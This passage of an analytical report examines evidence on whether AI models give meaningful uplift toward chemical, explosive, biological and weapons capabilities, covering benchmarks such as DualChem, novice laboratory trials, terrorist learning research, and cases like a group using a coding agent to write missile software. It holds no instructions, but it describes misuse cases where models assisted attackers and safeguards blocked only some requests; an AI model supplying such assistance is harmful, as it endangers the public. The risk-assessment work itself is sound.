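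### What DualChem measured

DualChem, a test released in October 2026, provides some evidence on what AI models can add to the knowledge of people who have studied chemistry. The company Scale AI developed it with advice from US government specialists. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a set of 600 questions about laboratory chemistry that either a legitimate researcher or a person with harmful aims might ask. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them.

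Scale AI tested more than 30 models. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry answered about 32% correctly without a model and about 48% with one, a gain of 16 percentage points and a ratio of 1.5. The gain counts as uplift in the strict sense only if the unassisted participants could use search engines and textbooks.

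Scores like these mean little without a human comparison. The developers of an earlier test, ChemBench, wondered whether 20%, 50% or 80% would be impressive, and invited chemists from their department to take the test. *Behind the ChemBench Paper* reports that the leading models already outperformed these chemists on significant parts of it. In DualChem the average model did much better than an unassisted graduate, but chemists with years of experience might do better than either.

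The assisted graduates scored no higher than the average model working alone, and well below the best one. If they were using one of the best models, they must have ignored or misunderstood some of its correct answers. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to include the AI's own score. The result suggests that graduates could get more uplift from a strong model by practising with it, even if the model did not improve.

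DualChem also bears on Danzig's view that trained chemists can follow written instructions. The graduates got about two-thirds of the questions wrong without help, so a first degree in chemistry evidently leaves large gaps in explicit knowledge, some of which a model filled. The cult's chemists may have known much more than these graduates, or the questions may have been harder than the problems the cult faced.

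### Why correct answers are not laboratory success

Nobody in DualChem had to do laboratory work by hand, notice that something had gone wrong or decide what to change. A person who scores 48% is also wrong more often than right, and in a real project one wrong decision may spoil the work that follows. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review, lists giving non-experts overconfident misinformation among the risks of chemical AI.

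The test could also understate what a trained person can achieve. Test-takers normally get one try at a question and no feedback, whereas chemists see the result of an experiment and can try again. A graduate who recognises a bad result can recover from a model's mistake when a beginner could not. Only a hands-on trial could show which of these effects is larger.

This is also why uplift to trained people matters at least as much as uplift to novices. Suppose a harmless laboratory task requires a correct plan and the skill to carry it out, and a model raises the share of people with a correct plan from 32% to 48%. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that trained people with a correct plan succeed 50% of the time, and novices with one succeed 2% of the time. The trained group's success rate then rises from 16% to 24%, and the novices' from 0.64% to 0.96%. Both rates rise by a factor of 1.5,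 but the trained group's absolute gain is 25 times as large. The two groups would add the same number of successes only if 25 novices attempted the task for every trained person.

Many discussions nevertheless concentrate on novices. Alampara and colleagues, for example, call it a critical question whether language models give malicious novices harmful knowledge that they could not easily find elsewhere. The term "novice" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's definition would include a person with a bachelor's degree in chemistry, who has far more laboratory experience than someone who has never studied a science. A result for "novices" could therefore apply to either group, although their chances of turning advice into a working experiment are very different.

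DualChem also found that models often recognised that a question could be misused, but in most cases still gave a substantive answer. Their judgements of how serious the risk was agreed only weakly with those of experts. Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may not be a sufficient safeguard. However, the questions were deliberately ambiguous, and most people who ask such questions are probably students or researchers, so a model that refused them all would be of little use to chemists.

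### Knowing chemistry and making good decisions

Models still seem to be worse at some decisions than at explanations. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a test of reasoning in legitimate drug research. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery*, describes its 99 problems, which come from 117 papers and patents. In each problem, a research team has some experimental results and must interpret them or choose what to do next.

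OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, up from 58.2% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it earned only about half the credit for selecting compounds and for predicting their numerical properties. Choosing well among uncertain options is much of what an experienced chemist learns on the job, so despite its high overall score, the model is weak in the area that most resembles tacit knowledge. If models keep improving at the recent rate, this weakness may not last long.

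The data may be part of the explanation. In *Chemistry is changing the way researchers develop AI technology* (Wampler, 2026), Nitesh Chawla, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, calls organic chemistry "a particularly demanding set of problems for AI". Alampara and colleagues explain that much work on AI in chemistry uses a few large, tidy datasets, many of them produced by computer calculations. Experimental results vary more, cost more to obtain and are spread across many small datasets, each with its own peculiarities. In one collection of chemical text, the largest dataset is about three million times the size of the smallest. General language models learn from such scattered material better than older methods do, but they cannot learn from unrecorded results.

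### From a plan to a finished experiment

Reviews of AI in chemistry distinguish the work of models from laboratory work. A model may propose a molecule, suggest how to make it or predict whether a reaction will work, but these are all predictions until an experiment confirms them. In one study, researchers showed that software built to discover drugs could propose tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. The OPCW's advisers see this as evidence that AI can reduce the expertise needed to identify dangerous chemicals. Alampara and colleagues argue that making such chemicals takes expertise, controlled materials and specialised equipment far beyond the reach of most non-state groups. They can both be right, because the advisers are describing how chemicals are identified and Alampara and colleagues are describing how they are made.

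Alampara and colleagues think the risks may remain manageable because tacit knowledge, equipment and controlled materials all limit what a user can do with a model's advice. They say nobody can fully acquire the tacit knowledge from textbooks or datasets, because chemists usually pass it on in conversation and often consider the details too small to write down. By that description, much of it is relational knowledge, and this part of the barrier would shrink if chemists began recording those details or discussing them with AI models.

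Their evidence about AI is also indirect. They rely mainly on OpenAI and Anthropic assessments of biological threats, which covered models from 2025 or earlier, and extend the conclusions to chemistry by analogy. This assumes that physical barriers work the same way in both fields, which is plausible for supplies and equipment but less so for skill, because many more people practise chemistry than biology in industry.

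However, they warn that even small reductions in the barriers could make a model a "force multiplier" for malicious users, and that real-world checks on materials sometimes fail. They want governments to regulate only a narrow class of advanced chemical models, such as those trained on sensitive data that is not widely available. They think it is difficult to remove dangerous knowledge from a general model, because the danger of chemical knowledge depends on its context and removing it may make the model less useful for legitimate work.

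Reliance on AI could also leave future chemists with less skill. Alampara and colleagues worry that students who delegate their work to a model will finish their assignments without learning the subject. They cite an analysis of more than 570,000 conversations between university users and Claude, which found that many users lacked the expertise to judge the answers. A chemistry degree might then become a less reliable sign of competence, so researchers who use degrees to choose participants for uplift trials would have to test the participants' skills directly.

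### The OPCW's assessment

The OPCW's advisers go further than Alampara and colleagues, saying that AI tools can already lower the technical barriers to planning chemical work and reduce the time it takes. They also expect automated laboratories to reduce the need for tacit knowledge in carrying out the work, though these laboratories are still most common in advanced research. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions to a company whose machines do the experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, software also decides which experiment to do next. The advisers cite a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations offering cloud laboratories.

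The reviews the advisers read disagree on how quickly automation will reduce the need for expertise. Some expect it to "deskill" complex tasks and open them to people without much laboratory experience. Another says that cost, intellectual property, safety and security make the long-term course hard to predict. The advisers therefore recommend that the OPCW formally monitor automated laboratories, hold practical exercises and pay particular attention to how far the need for human expertise declines. They also want the OPCW to help governments recognise signs of misuse and to work more closely with AI developers. They add that the technology is changing too quickly for a single assessment to remain sufficient for long.

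The group reviewed published research and heard from experts, but it did not measure how well people perform with and without AI. Its report is therefore better evidence about the direction of change than about the size of the change. The report supports the view that planning knowledge is already becoming easier to obtain, but its conclusions about practical skill are mostly forecasts.

If machines take over more of the manual work, the need for trained chemists will provide less protection, and controls on who may use the machines and for what will matter more. The 2025 review of language models in organic synthesis recommends separating capability from permission, so that a model can propose an experiment but cannot carry it out without restrictions. The laboratory would check users' identities, allow only approved actions, keep records, require approval in stages and have an emergency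 stop that works independently of the model. The review adds that having one generative model approve another's plan is not a sufficient safeguard.

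## Explosives: written instructions and practical experience

Instructions for making explosives were public long before language models, first in printed manuals and later on websites. If written instructions were all a violent group needed, the spread of the internet should have made bombings more common or more deadly. Terrorism researchers have argued since the 2000s about whether it did. They have good evidence on how violent groups learn, but much less on how often people who try to learn fail.

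### Techne and mētis

In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) uses two ancient Greek terms to explain why manuals were not enough for militants. Techne is abstract technical knowledge that people can set out in logical steps and pass on in a document. Mētis is practical knowledge that people gain gradually by doing something, and it varies from place to place. Kenney found that the internet let militants share a great deal of techne but was not particularly useful for passing on mētis. He thought this was one likely reason al-Qaeda had made so little use of the internet for training.

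His evidence came from five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, which he describes in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). He interviewed militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts. He also read court documents.

Formal education was a poor guide to competence. Kenney contrasts the medical doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 with the petty criminals who bombed London's transport system in 2005, killing 56 people, including themselves. The doctors were better educated but less skilled. However, two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan. Kenney thinks this training merely added to what they knew from growing up in Britain, but it could explain much of the difference between the two groups.

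Techne is close to what Collins calls explicit knowledge. Mētis is broader than somatic skill because it includes knowing how to get by in a particular society. For example, al-Qaeda first chose two veteran fighters as pilots for the attacks of September 2001, but they struggled even to rent an apartment in California. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years. Much of what Kenney calls mētis therefore has nothing to do with explosives, and a test of technical knowledge would not measure it.

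Kenney also describes a dilemma in gaining practical skill, since practising risks attracting police attention but inexperience leads to mistakes that the police may notice. He thought it had become much harder to gain experience in Britain, Spain and the United States after the attacks there. The value of a manual therefore depends partly on how vigilant the police are, and the barrier to gaining skill could weaken if governments paid less attention, even if nobody's technical knowledge improved.

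### The "virtual training camp"

Some early writers on terrorism and the internet treated online manuals as evidence of a "virtual training camp". Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*, examined who produced al-Qaeda's online training material and why. She found a vast amount of material but few organised efforts to train anyone. She called it a "resource bank", maintained and used largely by self-radicalised sympathisers. A physical training camp may offer the same information, but it also has instructors who watch people practise and correct them.

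Ramsay (2016), in *‘Terrorist’ Use of the Internet*, was more sceptical still, writing that online instructions were often unreliable and that even people with good ones found them difficult to follow in practice. Militants also had reason to distrust online sources, because Saudi intelligence and the CIA had jointly created what was possibly al-Qaeda's most trusted forum in 2009.

Ramsay's most important objection is that researchers had done very little systematic comparison between groups that used the internet and groups that didn't. The rough comparisons he could make showed no obvious advantage for the groups that used it. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, became notoriously lethal without apparently ever registering a website, and anarchist attacks in the late 19th century resembled recent jihadist ones in frequency and lethality.

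These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because police forces have changed too. The internet may have helped attackers and the police about equally, leaving the amount of violence much the same. Ramsay allows for something like this when he says that terrorists who use the internet are at best "running faster to stay in the same place". In that case, a steady number of attacks would be poor evidence of how much the internet had helped the attackers.

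*Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms* argues that online material became better at teaching over about ten years, which made it easier for jihadists, especially lone attackers, to teach themselves. Kenney's 2010 finding may therefore understate what later readers could learn alone. Jihadists made much less use of interactive online instruction from other jihadists, although the paper considers it potentially powerful. Kenney's finding also concerns documents, which cannot answer questions. Because a chatbot can, it is more like an instructor than a manual is, but the user still has to practice.

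### How groups differ in the way they learn

The largest body of data on this question covers 223 people in the UK who were convicted of terrorist offences or died carrying out an attack between 1990 and 2014. Paul Gill of University College London summarises it in VOX-Pol's *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*. He and his colleagues used news reports, court papers and other public sources to record what each person did online. They found that 54% had used the internet to learn about some part of their plans, rising to 76% from 2012 onwards.

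Far-right offenders were "3.39 times more likely" than jihadists to learn online. This must be a ratio of odds, because more than half of the whole sample learned online and three times that share would exceed 100%. Read as odds, the figures imply that roughly 78% of far-right offenders and 51% of jihadists learned online. The far-right percentage is uncertain because only about 25 of the 223 offenders were far-right.

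Lone attackers also learned online more often than cell members did. Gill, Corner and colleagues (2017), in *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, explain that lone attackers had no colleagues whose skills they could use, and that far-right offenders often had no like-minded people nearby. In their reply, *Same Kind of Different*, Taylor, Holbrook and Joinson (2017) similarly suggest that people look online for what they cannot get in person, and that the far right had far fewer places to gain practical skills.

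Learning online did not usually replace personal contact. People who learned online were more likely than others to have met fellow extremists face to face, and those who had attended training camps were more likely to have learned online. Gill and his colleagues found few cases that happened entirely online. This supports Kenney, because the people who read the most often also had someone to learn from. But it may also mean that more committed people did more of both.

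Taylor and colleagues question whether these data measure learning. A crude search may confuse the searcher, and a huge download may be no more useful than no information. Some plotters may have gone online only to check what somebody had already told them. If one member of a cell downloads a document and shares it with the others, the others appear not to have used the internet. Lone attackers could therefore seem to depend on online material more than cell members do, even if both depend on it equally.

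### The Norwegian case

Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist attacker as evidence against the tacit knowledge barrier. He taught himself from open sources and succeeded, which shows that making an explosive does not always require a teacher.

The case does not refute Kenney's main claim that people need practice. The Norwegian had no personal instruction, but a long piece of technical work is itself practice, so he may have acquired mētis along the way.

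Brent and McKelvey chose a successful case, but the doctors of 2007, who failed despite having scientific training and each other's help, would have been an equally striking case for the opposite conclusion. Neither example is a sound basis for estimating a success rate. Together they mainly show that formal education is a bad predictor of success.

The man also worked before today's chatbots existed. If his case shows that some people can overcome the tacit knowledge barrier with written sources, it also shows that they can do so without AI, which leaves less room for AI uplift to someone like him. AI could still matter for people less patient or less able than he was, but his success is not evidence about them.

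### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Extremists at first used AI mainly for propaganda. The German broadcaster DW reported in July 2026 that this was changing, citing analysts who had seen a notable rise during 2025 in cases where extremists used AI to plan or prepare attacks. In *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, counted at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America between the start of 2025 and October 2026.

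Official statements mostly establish that a suspect used AI, but not whether it mattered. After arresting a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, police said he was "alleged to have used artificial intelligence in the potential planning". In that statement, they did not claim that he needed AI to plan it.

In January 2025, after a soldier set off an explosion in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, Sheriff Kevin McMahill said the man had used ChatGPT in his planning and called this a "game-changer". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, answered that the model had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. Both statements could be true, because a new habit among attackers changes how the police investigate even if it gives the attackers no new abilities.

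Some findings come from outside the courts and the police. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism found that a group linked to al-Qaeda had consulted ChatGPT before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. A court might examine such a claim more strictly, but it would still not need to decide whether the attack depended on ChatGPT's help.

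The most detailed evidence that AI made a difference comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members repeatedly said that AI had brought practical gains, including more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. Juelich did not measure these gains or claim that AI had enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The former members may also credit AI with improvements that came from experience.

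Boko Haram had been fighting for years, so its members already had the mētis, or practical skill, that beginners lack. If their accounts are right, AI helped people who could already act on its advice, much as it may help trained chemists more than novices. The group also learned to use AI largely in person. Jihadists from abroad came to its camps to teach selected commanders, who then relied on specialist units, while ordinary fighters generally had to pass their questions up. Juelich thinks knowledge of how to use AI spread in the same ways that weapons skills had long spread between armed groups.

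### Why uplift is hard to define for explosives

Counting plots that involve chatbots cannot show uplift. By 2012 about three-quarters of the offenders in Gill's data were already learning online, so investigators would find chatbots in many plots even if they had only replaced search engines and gave no extra help. To detect uplift, researchers would need to compare similar plots with and without AI. Ramsay found that this kind of comparison was missing for the internet.

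Tech Against Terrorism tried to account for the baseline by asking whether models' answers went beyond what a web search easily finds. It put almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses to 27 models, and judged that about a third of the responses went further. Nobody tried to use the answers, so the result concerns only what models will write. The same is true of a covert test of common chatbots by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. "Easily found" is also hard to define when so much of the public material is unreliable. A skilled searcher has a very different baseline from a careless one, even though both can use the same websites.

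The success rate without AI is just as uncertain. In Gill's data, 14% of the convictions related to a completed attack, but this is not the share of attempts that succeed, because about half of the convictions were for supporting activities such as raising money, and several people could be convicted over one plot. The data also omit people who gave up without attracting attention. Some plots failed because the plotters lacked skill, and others because the police intervened first.

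Incomplete records of failed attempts can hide a rise in the success rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 out of 200 attempts succeed before a new technology appears, and that investigators learn of all the successes but only 40 of the failures. The recorded success rate is 10 in 50, or 20%, although the true rate is 5%. Now suppose that 20 out of 200 attempts succeed with the technology, and that investigators learn of all the successes and 80 of the failures because chat records make plots easier to find. The recorded rate is still 20%, or 20 in 100, although the true rate has doubled to 10%.

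Thresholds designed for catastrophes can also miss the harm from explosives. An attack with conventional explosives usually does far less harm than a nuclear weapon could, but people attempt such attacks much more often, so a small rise in the success rate could cause more deaths every year even if no single attack crossed a threshold. Tech Against Terrorism says that government reviews of new models treat terrorism as secondary to cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

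A success rate would also miss the kind of gain that the former Boko Haram members described. If a group that already carries out bombings begins to do more damage with each one, its score would stay the same on a test that records only whether people complete a task.

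## What text models and AI agents have been shown to supply

Research on explosives mostly lacks controlled comparisons, but biology has them because researchers can give beginners harmless laboratory tasks and count how many succeed with and without a model. Beginners with a model answer far more questions correctly than those without one, but have done only slightly better, if at all, at laboratory work. These trials tested only text assistance, so the evidence on agents comes from other sources.

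### Beginners at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of difficult problems to solve on a computer. Participants worked with either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. After statistical adjustment, participants got about 5% of the answers right without models and more than 17% with them.

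The paper describes this as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. A 5% chance of being right is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which is a chance of about 18%, or about three and a half times the original rate.

Four of the sets included scores from experts who used the internet but no AI, and beginners with models beat the experts on three of them. On a test of practical virology, beginners scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while the experts scored 22%. The comparison favors the beginners because they had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

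Models often did better alone than beginners did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while beginners using them scored 25%. The chemistry graduates in DualChem also did much worse than the best model working alone.

The advantage of having a model disappeared on one long problem for which everybody received the key scientific paper. People without a model scored 58% and people with one scored 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, because the paper was handed out, people only had to read it instead of searching the literature. If so, much of the uplift on other problems may have come from finding explicit knowledge. However, the organisers left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to answer, so this result is weak evidence.

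Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 participants did programming and longer problems. The size of the uplift on the written tests therefore depends heavily on how those ten people happened to use the models.

### Beginners at the bench

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot trial in which Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a harmless three-day experiment with bacteria. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT with the o1 model. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still arise by chance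 about one time in four.

After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. A laboratory test confirmed the product for three of the four with ChatGPT and two of the three without it. Experts gave hints to anyone who got stuck, so these high completion rates are weak evidence of how a beginner would do alone.

The pilot's most useful findings concern how people used the model. Romero-Severson and colleagues first tried a version of ChatGPT with video and speech. People found it distracting, and its instructions often mentioned a red button on equipment that had none. The text version seemed to solve that problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed the work.

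*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a much larger trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran for the research organisation Active Site. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five harmless tasks that together stood in for the process of producing a virus. Participants received goals without instructions and had to work out which supplies they needed. They could try each task as often as they liked.

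A randomized trial gave 76 people access to only the internet and 77 people access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was success at all three central tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded at all three.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The paper explains that participants had to succeed at three tasks in a row, and so few did that one or two lucky people could change the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised its rate to 7.8% and put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling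 of the odds of success.

The detailed results slightly favour the models. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 stages, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. Combining results from all the tasks, they estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (models reduce the chance of success) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The estimate still makes a very large effect on laboratory work unlikely for models of that period.

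The largest difference was in growing cells. 69% of people with models succeeded, about six days sooner than those with only the internet, of whom 55% succeeded. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because students usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and recognise healthy ones. Yet more than half of the people with only the internet taught themselves within weeks. This supports the view of Jia and colleagues that beginners can learn basic manual skills fairly quickly, with or without AI.

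The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

### Why results differ between the desk and the bench

The computer study and the eight-week trial used models from about the same period, so newer models do not explain the difference in their results. Part of the difference comes from how often people succeeded without a model. The computer study's problems were so hard that people without models got only about 5% right, which left room for a large relative improvement. In the trial's cell-growing task, 55% succeeded without a model, so even perfect help could have raised the success rate to only 1.8 times that level.

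Experts write most test questions, using technical language and including the relevant facts. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter. Hong and colleagues think this may be one reason why models that score well on tests helped beginners less than their scores suggested. Many participants also used the models narrowly. About 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, although they could have photographed their work to ask what was wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not noticeably more successful at growing cells.

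Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. People with and without access to models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between weeks two and eight, those with access came to think less of the models' help, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them.

Written advice must also fit the place where somebody uses it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's essay in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs mentions differences in water, equipment, supplies and local expertise that standard instructions do not cover. The imaginary red button at Los Alamos is a simple example. A model may be trained on a great deal of text about a type of machine and still have no information about the particular machine in use.

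Beginners in the computer study also trusted wrong answers. When they said they were 100% confident, their answers scored about 45% on average with models and 35% without. A person who is certain of a wrong answer is unlikely to check that answer when an experiment fails.

### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

Some commentators took the result of the eight-week trial as proof that tacit knowledge had held the beginners back, while others said the models had not been good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested these explanations for SecureBio and RAND by reviewing participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

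The main task required participants to choose the right components from a list and a suitable method on a computer, then carry out the experiment by hand. Of the 60 participants with models who requested materials, the original records showed that 56 asked for the right components. Only 12 succeeded, so most of the failures appeared to happen at the bench.

The notebooks told a different story. Many people had requested several components, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

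| Stage reached by people with models | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

The original records implied that 12 of 56 people, or 21%, succeeded once they had the right components. The corrected figure is 12 of the 29 people who had a workable plan, or 41%. About half of those who requested materials had already failed at planning, which required no manual skill.

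Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the other 31 people might have made mistakes at the bench even with a good plan, so the reanalysis does not show that they failed only because of bad advice. If they had been as skilled as the 29, better plans would have raised the number of successes from 12 to about 25. If none of them had enough skill to succeed, better plans would have changed nothing. The true effect probably lies between these extremes.

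These figures also cover only the people who had models, so they can't show whether people planned worse with a model's advice than with a web search. This task was the only one of the 22 stages at which the internet group was ahead, so poor advice may have cancelled out the benefits of having a model.

The trial is therefore much weaker evidence for a tacit knowledge barrier than it first appeared. Choosing the components required only explicit knowledge, and the models failed to supply it. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so a large obstacle remained after planning. Part of it was probably a lack of manual skill. Bad luck, lack of time and further bad advice may account for the rest.

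The notebooks are consistent with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning about model errors. The beginners did not notice a bad plan that an experienced biologist would probably have caught. However, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial. The older models were also much worse at handling badly written questions, which beginners tend to ask. SecureBio had already argued that people overstate the tacit knowledge barrier, but anyone with access to the notebooks could check its count.

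More accurate advice should lead to more success in the lab, but only a new trial can show how much, and such trials are slow. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a researcher who helped set up the Active Site study, that study took four people more than a year, and skilled organisers are harder to find than money. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that tests clearly showed its 2025 models to be well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

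### Agents and work done in software

Research on hacking shows how quickly agents can make a null result for text assistance out of date. In an earlier RAND trial, people attempting hacking tasks with help from AI generally struggled, and the researchers found no significant uplift. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then compared agents with humans and concluded that the AI of April 2026 had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

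Hacking suits agents because it happens entirely in software. An agent can run a program, read the error message and try again within seconds, so it doesn't depend on a beginner to describe the problem correctly. The user's lack of skill, which limited the earlier trial, matters much less when the user only sets the goal.

Some scientific work also takes place entirely in software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on specialised biological programs and found that they could choose programs and begin to use them. This could reduce the expertise a user needs. The researchers call for further tests of whether agents can design things with these programs. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises the possibility that agents will coordinate a whole project, from planning through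 laboratory automation to repeatedly improving the results.

The clearest case of AI agents replacing skilled people in weapons work comes from Yemen. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a group in the north of the country had used Anthropic's Claude Code agent in place of human software engineers to write software for guided rockets and missiles. Members of the group ran several agents at once and gave each a role, such as writing or reviewing code.

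The group test-fired one rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. Anthropic blocked many but not all of the group's requests and banned the accounts it could link to them. By then, the group had built simulation tools that it could keep using without Claude.

Security expert Bruce Schneier commented in *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026) that AI spreads expertise and capability. That is true of the software in this case, but Anthropic says the people in its weapons development cases already had hardware expertise and access to the hardware. Claude supplied engineering labour to an organised group, which is very different from turning beginners into missile engineers.

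A companion study, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), makes the same distinction. It finds that models can write software but cannot manufacture parts, and that access to materials and manufacturing equipment remains an important constraint "for now". The researchers ran their own tests in simulation and acknowledge that nothing replaces testing real hardware. A simulation includes only the conditions its makers thought of. The failed rocket test may have exposed a condition they missed, or the fault may have been in the hardware or the group's assembly of the parts.

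It is also unknown how much the agents advanced the programme. Anthropic could see the group's conversations with Claude but had only a limited view of the rest of the programme, and there is no similar group without AI to compare it with. Without the agents, the members might have found human engineers or used existing software, but taken longer. The case does show that agents can do skilled software work for a weapons programme.

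### Automated laboratories

Robotic laboratories can let AI agents run physical experiments. According to Asia Times, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026 that GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 biological experiments in a robotic cloud laboratory. People set the goal, robots did the experiments, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The cost of producing a protein fell by 40%.

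No beginner did the bench work, so the difficulties that held back participants in the bench trials largely disappeared. The work still depended on the skills of the professionals who had built and maintained the laboratory. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* warns against crediting a language model with results that come from a system of software, robots, instruments and people. The same model would have achieved far less with an ordinary bench and an untrained user.

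Automated laboratories also have trouble with unwritten knowledge. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for these laboratories, notes that written biological procedures often rest on assumptions that an AI system may fail to recognise. One remedy is to record what experts do when something goes wrong. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system in which scientists review a reconstruction of each run and note corrections, which the system adds to its training data. This turns relational tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, but only for work that experts are willing to supervise and record.

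Agents are also beginning to diagnose faults. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent chose measurements and interpreted the results in a chemistry laboratory. It noticed when samples had failed to transfer properly and identified the best of the tested conditions, and a separate analysis produced the same ranking. Recognising a failed transfer is a simple form of troubleshooting, and the laboratory's instruments produced clear data. This is still far from the judgement that Jia and colleagues think takes people years to acquire.

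In the same system, the agent cannot access the instrument directly or change the limits that researchers have set, and no experiment runs until a researcher has approved the series. These controls don't protect against a dishonest researcher who can approve experiments.

Customers who use laboratories remotely are harder to supervise. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a plan by researchers in the field, says that remote laboratories make sophisticated experiments easier for non-experts, and that current biosecurity policy does not address the risk of misuse. Someone can design an experiment in one country that robots carry out in another. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, says that these laboratories are hard to fit into export controls.

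The plan reports proposals for laboratories to check their customers' identities and form a security consortium, modelled on the voluntary system that companies selling made-to-order DNA already use. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that a US Senate bill introduced in February 2026 would legally require DNA companies to screen orders and verify customers.

*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that counts of cloud laboratories have been inflated and warns that false alarms could drive away allies. The small number of cloud laboratories makes supervision easier, because a few companies can agree on checks much more readily than thousands of laboratories could. This is a reason to introduce the checks before the industry grows.

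### How far the biology results carry over

The evidence differs across Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. Text models appear to supply a good deal of relational knowledge, since beginners with models answered questions about practical laboratory problems that they could not answer with a web search. But the tests did not separate know-how that experts leave unsaid from published facts that are hard to find, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from tacit knowledge.

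Models have helped less with somatic skill. The people with models who grew cells still had to practise, and many people without models learned the same skill. The six-day difference suggests that advice may have shortened the practice. Automated laboratories make the user's manual skill unnecessary rather than teaching it.

The trials provide almost no evidence about collective knowledge. Participants worked alone, but in laboratories that experienced teams had equipped, stocked and made safe, so everyone benefited from those teams' shared knowledge, with or without a model. Hong and colleagues caution that their results do not show whether participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project. The group in Yemen divided work among Claude agents as a team would, but the group's own members already knew the hardware.

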